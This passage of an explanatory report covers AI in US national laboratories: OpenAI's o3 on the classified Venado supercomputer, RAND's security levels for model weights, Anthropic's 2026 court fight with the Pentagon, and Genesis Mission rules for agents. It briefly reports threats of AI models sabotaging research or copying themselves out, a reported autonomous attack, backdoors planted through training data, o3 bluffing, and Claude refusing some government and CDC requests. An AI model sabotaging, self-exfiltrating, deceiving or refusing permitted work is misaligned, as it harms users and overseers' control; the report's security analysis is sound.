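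Civilian ownership does not guarantee rules on AI, either. NLR's February 2026 *Appropriate Use Policy*, which covers a civilian national laboratory's computers, prohibits classified work and the design of weapons of mass destruction but has no clause on AI models or agents. The computing policy that C3+3 publishes for machines at Idaho National Laboratory does prohibit DeepSeek's models, including those with downloadable weights, on all devices that the Energy Department owns. Researchers therefore cannot use those devices to test whether a DeepSeek model deceives its users.

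## OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos

Venado, the supercomputer that Los Alamos moved from open science to its classified network, runs a model supplied by OpenAI. The company may therefore help decide who inspects the model, who updates it and what the laboratory uses it for. Someone also has to protect the model's weights from theft.

### From open science to secret work

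Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024) dates the Venado supercomputer's opening ceremony to April 15, 2024. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia helped design the machine. Its 2,560 main chips each combine a conventional processor with a graphics processor, so the machine suits both simulation and AI. In its first year, researchers used it to study new materials, disease treatments and the resilience of the electricity grid.

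Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) reported that summer that laboratory staff expected to use Venado for both public and classified research. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing at the laboratory, said the plan had always been to move the machine to the secure network. He added that the move "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast. Researchers using Venado during its open period may therefore have had less time than they expected.

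Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced its agreement with OpenAI on January 30, 2025. OpenAI would install one of its o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said Microsoft would help with the deployment but did not explain how. In June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, OpenAI and Los Alamos had announced a joint study of the risks of using generative AI in a working laboratory.

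In May 2025, OpenAI representatives accompanied by armed guards brought the weights of o3, then one of the company's newest models, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. This account comes from *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 Vox article by Joshua Keating, who had visited the laboratory in January. Keating writes that the supercomputer, Venado, moved to the secure network in August, after a period of wider scientific use, but the laboratory was already describing the move in May. It is therefore unclear whether o3 ever did unclassified work on Venado.

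On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos director Thom Mason called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

### What the laboratories use it for

The launch announcement gives two examples of Venado's new work: studying how plutonium ages and making sure guardrails against biological threats work. The first is part of the weapons programme's checks on old warheads. NNSA (2025) also mentioned analysing diagnostic data, designing experiments and improving how its facilities run, though it was describing its use of AI in general.

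Researchers type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Mike Lang, who heads the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped that AI could help find explosives that are less likely to go off when dropped, or weapon parts that are cheaper and safer to make. Neither man described a finished result from o3.

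Venado also simulates how a damaged or ageing weapon would behave. Physics codes presumably still do those calculations, while o3 helps people write software, plan runs and interpret the output. The published accounts do not give each one's share of the machine's time.

Little has been published about what has changed since the launch. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) and *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) both mention "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, but neither names a successor to o3. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by August 2026 other government users could get GPT-5.6, a much newer model, through a cloud service with federal security approval. Los Alamos may have updated its copy without announcing it, but if it has not, scientists with access to some of the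 country's most closely guarded data are using an older model than many civil servants are.

Other companies may also supply models for Venado. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) covers companies and other bodies that want to join its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science. But there has been no announcement of a second company's model on Venado.

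### Who controls the weights and the terms of use

The briefcases settle one point: a full copy of the weights went to Los Alamos. The laboratory does not simply send questions to a model on OpenAI's servers. Much else about the arrangement remains private:

- who holds the keys that decrypt the weights, and whether laboratory staff can read the weights or only question the model
- who decides when to install a new version
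- whether OpenAI can demand its copy back
- whether the laboratories may train the model further on their own data.

Keating describes the records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests as training data for AI, but does not report that anyone has used them to retrain o3. A model retrained on those records could reveal weapons secrets to anyone who held its weights, so the government could hardly return it to OpenAI, even if the company still owned the original.

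OpenAI has published only one sentence that resembles usage terms, in which it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security work and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with clearances. The company did not say who would review uses, what standard they would apply or whether OpenAI could refuse a use. It described the nuclear work as reducing the risk of war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. That description might cover studying the plutonium in America's own warheads, but it could also mean only arms control and protection against theft.

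The December 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and the Energy Department provides for sharing information and leaves the rules for particular projects to later agreements. The Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI are slightly better documented, because a lawsuit by The Intercept forced the release of more than 400 pages of AI contracts. They include one on OpenAI's classified deployment, though many of the pages are heavily redacted, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

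Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 showed that terms of use can matter a great deal. But to enforce its terms on an isolated network, OpenAI would have to rely on its cleared researchers, reports from the laboratories, or the threat of withholding the next model.

### RAND's five security levels

Stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. RAND, an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (RAND, 2024). A thief with the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief could also ignore the developer's restrictions, and the developer could not monitor the stolen copy or switch it off.

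RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Login with more than a password, regular software updates, basic limits on access |
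| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal employees | Very few people with access, a narrow software interface to the weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of defence |
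| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights even during use, audited hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for top-secret information, tight limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

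The biggest change at SL3 is that the defender no longer fully trusts its own staff. If most employees can reach the weights only through a program that passes questions in and answers out, a disloyal employee, or a hacker with that employee's password, could steal little.

At SL4, the defender no longer relies on software alone, because a state may know of flaws that the software's makers have not found. One proposed remedy is a hardware device that limits how fast data can leave, since the weights can run to terabytes. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second is plenty for typed answers, but a one-terabyte file would take about 116 days to get out, which gives guards a long time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered this idea very useful and easy to live with, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would get in the way of legitimate work.

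They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements that nobody has been able to test properly in public. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

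### Work on the highest level since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has since tried to turn SL5 into something engineers could build. It brings together security staff from AI companies, former government officials and data-centre specialists. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings and chips because they take years to plan.

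The design has an isolated network with a smaller "weight enclave" inside it. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens in the enclave, including training the model, running it to answer questions and studying its internal workings. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only software that staff have tested and signed. Large transfers out of it must travel on encrypted physical media, much as o3 reached Los Alamos in briefcases. Researchers elsewhere on the isolated network can run experiments without direct access to the weights.

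Current chips offer only limited protection for a model. Nvidia's Blackwell processors can shield a model's memory from the rest of the computer, but this depends on the security of a separate conventional processor. Chipmakers also do not claim that their commercial designs can withstand physical tampering. Venado's chips are a generation older than Blackwell, so they are unlikely to protect a model better.

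Vetting staff is another difficulty. The draft proposes five grades of vetting for company employees, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private scheme can be good enough without government help. Nevo, who also led the RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not produce this level of security.

Locking up the weights does not protect the know-how behind better models, which is also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar set of levels to this know-how. An employee can give some of it away in a short conversation, and a visitor might pick it up from a screen.

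### What a classified site provides and what it lacks

As a weapons laboratory, Los Alamos already has several protections that an AI company would have to set up. It has guarded buildings, computers with no internet connection, and government-vetted staff. Its couriers and security officers are used to handling material that foreign intelligence services want. If the only worry were a foreign hacker attacking over the internet, Venado would probably be one of the safest places to keep a model.

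Isolated networks can still be breached, however, because a memory stick, replacement part or maintenance laptop can carry malicious software into them. RAND includes intrusion into networks with no internet connection among the 38 methods of attack it lists, and cites Iran's nuclear programme as an example of a well-defended organisation that suffered a severe breach.

Cleared staff can also betray their employer. RAND's list of severe breaches also includes US intelligence agencies, which vet their people at least as carefully as the weapons laboratories do. A clearance doesn't limit how much a person can copy. At Los Alamos, ordinary users probably pose little danger to the weights, since they only exchange text with the model. The greater risk comes from the administrators who install and maintain it. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI has disclosed whether two people must be present when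 someone handles the weights.

The model itself might act as an insider. Thiergart and colleagues include AI systems that try to sabotage research or copy themselves elsewhere among the threats, and note that defences against foreign spies would also stop much of this. Their first draft has no measures designed specifically for this threat. Kelley reports that one of OpenAI's advanced models was involved in an autonomous digital attack in the summer of 2026, so the danger is no longer purely hypothetical. An isolated network would make it hard for such a model to reach the outside world, but would do less to protect files and programs on the same network.

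A classified site also cannot be sure that everything it buys is secure. For SL5, RAND recommends that a defender make its own hardware and software or buy only from extremely reliable suppliers. Venado's processors, the rest of the machine and the model all came from commercial companies with their own suppliers. Someone who tampered with o3's training data could in principle have planted a hidden behaviour in the weights before armed guards escorted them into the building. According to Thiergart and colleagues, reliably detecting malicious training data is an unsolved research problem.

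Los Alamos cannot secure copies of the weights held elsewhere. OpenAI was also serving o3 to paying customers, so the same or very similar weights sat in commercial data centres. Some developers still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, as the task force's lead said in a talk called *Security*. A spy who wanted o3 would look for the least protected copy, which was almost certainly not the one in New Mexico. The laboratory's precautions do much more to protect what the government has added, such as its scientists' questions, the model's answers and any version trained on weapons data.

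### What isolation costs

Scientists doing open research were the first to be harmed when Venado moved to classified work. The move cut off a number of their projects, according to Vox. Open research that needed a machine like Venado could be without one for two or three years, based on NNSA's schedule for Vision, the planned unclassified machine.

Safety researchers without clearances can no longer examine the model in the setting where it is now used. Government evaluators with clearances could do some of that work through classified testing, and OpenAI's own cleared researchers can advise, but neither group could freely show its evidence to outside experts.

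Before the Venado agreement, the laboratory's biologists worked with OpenAI to assess whether advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. That experience is relevant, but the work evaluated capability and provides little evidence about whether a model deceives its users. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, told Keating that he had never discussed the probability of an AI catastrophe with colleagues. A laboratory can take a model's everyday errors seriously without discussing catastrophe, but his remark does not suggest much internal demand for tests of deception.

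Updates also take longer on an isolated network. OpenAI can replace a model on its own servers for every customer at once. But for Venado, somebody has to prepare a version that runs on the laboratory's hardware, carry the weights to New Mexico, get security approval and check that existing tools still work. Some of this delay is deliberate. RAND's example of SL5 discipline is a rule against plugging an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

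Fault reports have to go the other way, from the laboratory to OpenAI, which may be harder. Suppose a weapons scientist finds a false statement in o3's output that it has checked a calculation. The conversation that proves the fault may be classified, in which case the scientist could not send it to OpenAI. A cleared OpenAI researcher could read it on site but could not take it back to the engineers who train the models. The scientist could instead write an unclassified description, but it would have to leave out the details of the problem and perhaps the words that triggered the error. Any fix would then have to go through the slow update process.

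If the same fault were common, OpenAI would learn of it much sooner from its commercial customers. It would be slowest to learn of faults that appear only in weapons work. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the Los Alamos deployment, and one reader there complained of o3's willingness to bluff and hoped that the laboratories used it only for tasks they could verify. That comment is not evidence of what has happened on Venado, but the weapons laboratories do have an advantage in verification, because they can check many of the model's answers against simulations and decades of test data. To check a summary of a long document or a claim about which files the model has read, someone would have to repeat the work.

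## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

OpenAI's terms for Venado are mostly private. Much more is public about the limits that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set for the US military, because the two sides fought over them in court in 2026. The most detailed public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August 27 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, mostly in Anthropic's favour.

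### How a supplier can limit what a government does

A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, add separate software that detects or blocks harmful activity, or write restrictions into a contract. The commercial version of Claude has all three kinds of limit. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which has weaker technical limits.

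Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they work even on a network that the supplier cannot see. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to allow suitable uses.

The separate software on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

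Anthropic had only its contract to limit how the Pentagon used Claude. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the military used the model.

After delivering a model, Anthropic also cannot alter it or shut it down, and can change Claude's behaviour only by supplying a new version. Before a new version goes into service, the Pentagon and the companies that host it test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare the answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The ruling does not state whether they include checks for deception.

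### The demand and the refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so the company was not opposed to military work in general. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

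The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken department-wide policy.

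Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

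On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote a four-page risk memorandum on March 2. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The California ruling dates that order to March 5. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows a later appeals court opinion, gives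 March 6.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon bases its case on democratic authority. Voters choose the president and Congress, who make the law on war and surveillance, but nobody elects an AI company's executives. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders would have to obey several companies' rules as well as the law, and those companies would claim a say in how their rules were interpreted.

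The Pentagon also had practical complaints. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on such a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it. Even so, an officer could reasonably worry that Anthropic might object to a later operation.

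According to WFMD, a local radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, accepting the prohibitions would have changed little for the Pentagon in practice, but it objected to letting a company write and interpret them.

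Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A manufacturer usually knows things about its product that a customer's tests may miss, and here a rare error could kill people. But the Pentagon also tests Claude and knows far more about combat. Joint tests might have settled much of this disagreement, though their results could change as models improve.

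Anthropic made a different argument about surveillance, saying that AI makes new kinds possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, software could presumably combine records that an agency already holds lawfully into profiles of millions of people, which would take human analysts far too long. Better models would make this worse. The Pentagon's argument from democracy is stronger here, because it is Congress's job to decide what surveillance the law should allow. But if the law is out of date, allowing "all lawful uses" offers no protection until Congress updates it.

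Anthropic's best reply to the charge that it wanted a veto was that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But the switch was slow because the military had come to depend on Claude, and a supplier's refusal can work much like a temporary veto when the customer has no ready alternative. In September Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

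### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on March 9. One went to the federal district court in northern California and the other to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
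| Emergency ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | To secure a contract term it considered essential |
| Whether Anthropic had fair notice | No | Yes |

The military procurement law is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, add malicious functions to it or otherwise undermine it. The California court held that this meant covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Michael's memorandum had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government could not show how Anthropic would do this and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. The court answered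 that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to prevent a hasty designation. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. The law required the letters to Congress to discuss milder measures, but they did not. The court still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

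The appeals court in Washington hinted at its thinking in April, when it weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found "ample support" for excluding Claude, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They concluded that the president and the secretary of war must balance the risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

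The two courts applied different laws, so both could be right about what counts as a risk. Their findings on why the government acted and whether it gave fair notice are harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging largely the same events. The emails and the public statements from February considerably support the California court's account of the motive. But the Pentagon had been demanding the contract term for months before Amodei publicly refused.

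On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its September ruling, either through the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent reported on October 21 that seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned that the ruling threatened every defence contractor.

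The petition was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That record is suggestive but short. Both rulings therefore appear to stand at the start of December 2026. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 law, but the California judgment forbids the wider government ban.

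Even if Anthropic wins, the military might not go back to using Claude. Michael estimated that by September 10, after the original 180 days had run out, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models. He expected the move to be finished by the end of the month.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Google, OpenAI and xAI had each signed an agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's. Biddle found in the released contracts that the companies had promised to build prototype AI tools for work ranging from combat to logistics. Redactions in the contracts prevent a clause-by-clause comparison with Anthropic's limits. But Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so new or renewed agreements with these companies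 presumably allow any lawful use.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. Amodei runs a rival company, which is a reason for some caution about his verdict. Depending on its design, a safety layer could restrict the military more than a contract term that the supplier cannot enforce, but it would do little if the Pentagon could switch it off or ask for a more compliant model. According to the headline of a companion article to Biddle's, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI "designed to rarely say no".

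By September, soldiers using Maven, a military data system from the software company Palantir, had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He said this during a lawsuit and gave no test results. But the switch does show how weak one supplier's terms are when its competitors will accept fewer limits. The Pentagon's new policy of buying several models will weaken them further.

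### How the dispute reached civilian researchers

Trump's order applied to the whole government, so it affected civilian agencies within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Claude on a shared AI platform. The State Department and the Treasury dropped Claude. On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to approve a Claude model, and NASA ended at least some of its staff's access. The agencies mostly cited the president's order, and the court record contains no earlier supply-chain concern about Anthropic from any of them.

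NNSA, which funds the weapons laboratories, followed on March 2. It told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's models, and it sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The California court does not name any laboratory or project that stopped. Read literally, the instruction could have covered more than secret weapons research, because NNSA also funds the university centres that use Tuolumne. A graduate student who used Claude to help write an unclassified turbulence code might have had to stop too.

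Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic could have reached even further, into civilian research. Many universities do research for the Pentagon, and under his wording, one with a military contract might have had to cancel Claude in its biology department too. The government later conceded that no law allowed such a ban, but until the court blocked it, companies had to guess whether it applied to their work. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and has no military role.

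The March 26 injunction removed the legal basis for the civilian bans after about four weeks. In August the court held that the Department of Energy (NNSA's parent) and seven other civilian agencies had acted unlawfully in ending their use of Claude. NASA and the National Security Agency had already begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, according to news reports that the court cites. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then defending its exclusion of Anthropic.

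The exclusion still in force under the 2018 law covers the Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' work on them. A university scientist with an account on a Pentagon supercomputer therefore probably could not use Claude there, even for unclassified research. The designation does not appear to bind the Department of Energy, so a colleague working on one of its machines could still use Claude if the department and the laboratory agreed.

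## The Genesis Mission and its platform for science and security

The Department of Energy is linking the computers of its civilian and weapons laboratories through the Genesis Mission, its programme to apply AI to science. President Trump launched the mission on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the department to create the American Science and Security Platform, which will combine supercomputers, cloud services, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The order also settles who writes the platform's common rules.

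### Who makes the rules under the order

| Section | Subject | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | Priorities, and the merging of the department's resources into one platform | Secretary of Energy |
| 2(c) | General leadership and coordination between agencies | President's science adviser |
| 3(b) | Security of the platform, including classification, supply chains and cybersecurity | Secretary of Energy |
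| 5(a) | How other agencies' data and computers join | Science adviser, with the agencies |
| 5(c) | Access, vetting, model sharing and ownership rules for outside partners | Secretary of Energy, in coordination with the science adviser and the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency |

The Secretary of Energy has most of the power over the platform, including operating it and deciding how to secure it. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, can issue guidance. The Pentagon can take part like any other agency, but the order gives it no authority over the platform's rules.

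Non-federal collaborators face stricter terms than federal agencies do. Section 5(c) requires "uniform and stringent" access and security rules for them, and procedures to ensure "the highest standards of vetting" for users. Agencies that contribute data or computers are only "encouraged" to adopt suitable security measures.

The order does not define those standards. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out that the order left open who could use the platform, how officials would vet users, and whether it would serve science broadly or only national security priorities. A scientist whom the department turned away could not rely on the order in court, because it creates no enforceable rights.

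Section 6 requires the Secretary to report to the President every year on the platform's operation, integration across the laboratories, users and training, research results, partnerships with companies, and any new powers the mission needs. The required topics do not include safety testing of models or security incidents. A separate order, EO 14409, deals with government testing of advanced models. The first report was due on November 24, 2026, and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

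### How the department built the platform

Four months before the order, Congress appropriated $40 million for an "American Science Cloud", which the Genesis Mission then adopted as part of its platform, according to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. The cloud is mostly a layer of software over computers the department already had. It offers a data catalogue, a common way to submit jobs to several computing centres, and a gateway to commercial AI models. A sister project, the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), builds shared tools for AI models and agents.

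National laboratory staff run both projects. An organisation chart from the American Science Cloud shows a director and chief information security officer from Oak Ridge and a science council whose nine members all come from national laboratories. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sit on an industry council. Neither council has a university member.

The mission grew quickly in 2026. Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the department announced 278 projects at the mission's first summit in July, where Kratsios spoke of more than $5 billion in federal commitments. More than 15 agencies now take part, including the Pentagon, NASA and the Department of Homeland Security, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The number of official research challenges rose from 26 to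 33, and one is to design weapons systems faster. In October the Department of Energy added 12 large awards worth $159 million, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which puts the first year's total at 297 projects.

The $5 billion figure is hard to interpret because an executive order cannot create new funding, so much of it may be money that agencies already planned to spend. The department's own awards are far smaller. It gave out $320 million in December 2025, largely to national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*), and offered about $294 million more in a 2026 funding call.

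### Secret work and the Aires Tide test vehicle

The platform is meant for classified work as well as open science. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, describes software for AI agents "on open and classified systems" and an approach to securing models at different classification levels. According to a 2026 presentation from Argonne National Laboratory, the infrastructure team is responsible for the security of models, data and systems. Presumably, open and classified projects will share software while classified data stays on classified networks.

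In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that it called the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". Its three laboratories and its Kansas City plant developed the vehicle with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing, and dropped it twice in May from 32,000 feet over an Army range in Utah. NNSA said this approach was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, but it published no budget or start date that would let outsiders check those figures. It also did not explain what the AI contributed.

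The order is meant to bring universities, companies and laboratories together, but the designers of the platform's first showpiece used two classified computers, Venado and El Capitan.

### Who can log in

In May 2026 only the department's laboratories had access to the American Science Cloud, and staff admitted users from an approved list, according to Childers (2026), in *Intro to AmSC for HEP*, a talk for particle physicists. The cloud has since admitted outsiders who hold a particular kind of award. The American Science Cloud's instructions for new users set out the steps:

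1. A team wins a "Phase I" award from the department, fills in a questionnaire about the resources it needs, and waits for approval to use the Model Access Gateway, the service that connects users to AI models.
2. The lead investigator and each team member apply for accounts, and staff review the applications.
3. The lead investigator registers the project.
4. The lead investigator or a deputy approves each person who asks to join it.

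GovCIO reported that the first funding round would give 342 organisations access, a much wider group than in May. A university scientist without an award still cannot apply.

The instructions do not explain what the reviewers check, and they do not mention nationality or a background investigation. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (March 2026) stated that a "DOE-wide expert group" was devising the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting, but did not name its members. The laboratories wrote the published steps, while this group has been writing the vetting standard. Outsiders cannot yet tell what "the highest standards" means in practice.

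An account on the cloud also did not give access to every supercomputer connected to it, at least at first. Corley (2026), in *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections*, listed the need for a separate account at each centre among the gaps to close by October. Until the department closes that gap, each laboratory uses its own checks to decide who can use its machines. For foreign scientists, those checks include the department's order on access by foreign nationals.

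The funding rules also limit who can take part. Under the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), investigators do not have to be US citizens or permanent residents. A foreign institution can join a team but cannot lead it, and the department advises applicants to show that no American partner has the same abilities. A Phase I team must include partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and a third group of mainly universities and non-profits. Universities therefore cannot apply without a laboratory or a company. The larger Phase II teams need both a laboratory and a company, while a university is optional.

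### Rules for AI agents

The Department of Energy has published rules for AI agents, which the Pentagon's supercomputing programme has not. *AI Security and Safety*, its unsigned guide for Genesis teams, sets twelve minimum rules. Teams may not give a model classified, export-controlled or otherwise restricted information unless the data's owner and the responsible institution have approved the exact service being used. They must be able to stop an agent from outside, for instance by cancelling its login, because they should not rely on the model to stop itself. They must also enforce limits in software that the model cannot change, so an instruction such as "never delete files" is not enough.

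The minimum rules require a person to approve certain actions in advance, including installing software, submitting large computing jobs and controlling equipment. This would have changed some of the platform's early demonstrations. At an event in April 2026, less than two weeks after a court blocked the civilian bans on Claude, researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run a small training job on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne. It wrote the program, moved the files, submitted the job and reported the result in under two minutes without help. Another agent moved a program from Frontier to Polaris, set up the software it needed and fixed six errors, also without help. Under the rules, someone would have to approve that software setup. Corley also reported that agents confused stalled jobs with running ones, a practical reason to have a person check.

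The guide does not replace the rules of a team's home institution, so a university can set stricter rules. The Department of Energy's general policy on generative AI covers the development of applications for the Genesis Mission but excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, so other rules must apply to classified work.

### Safety tests and independent research

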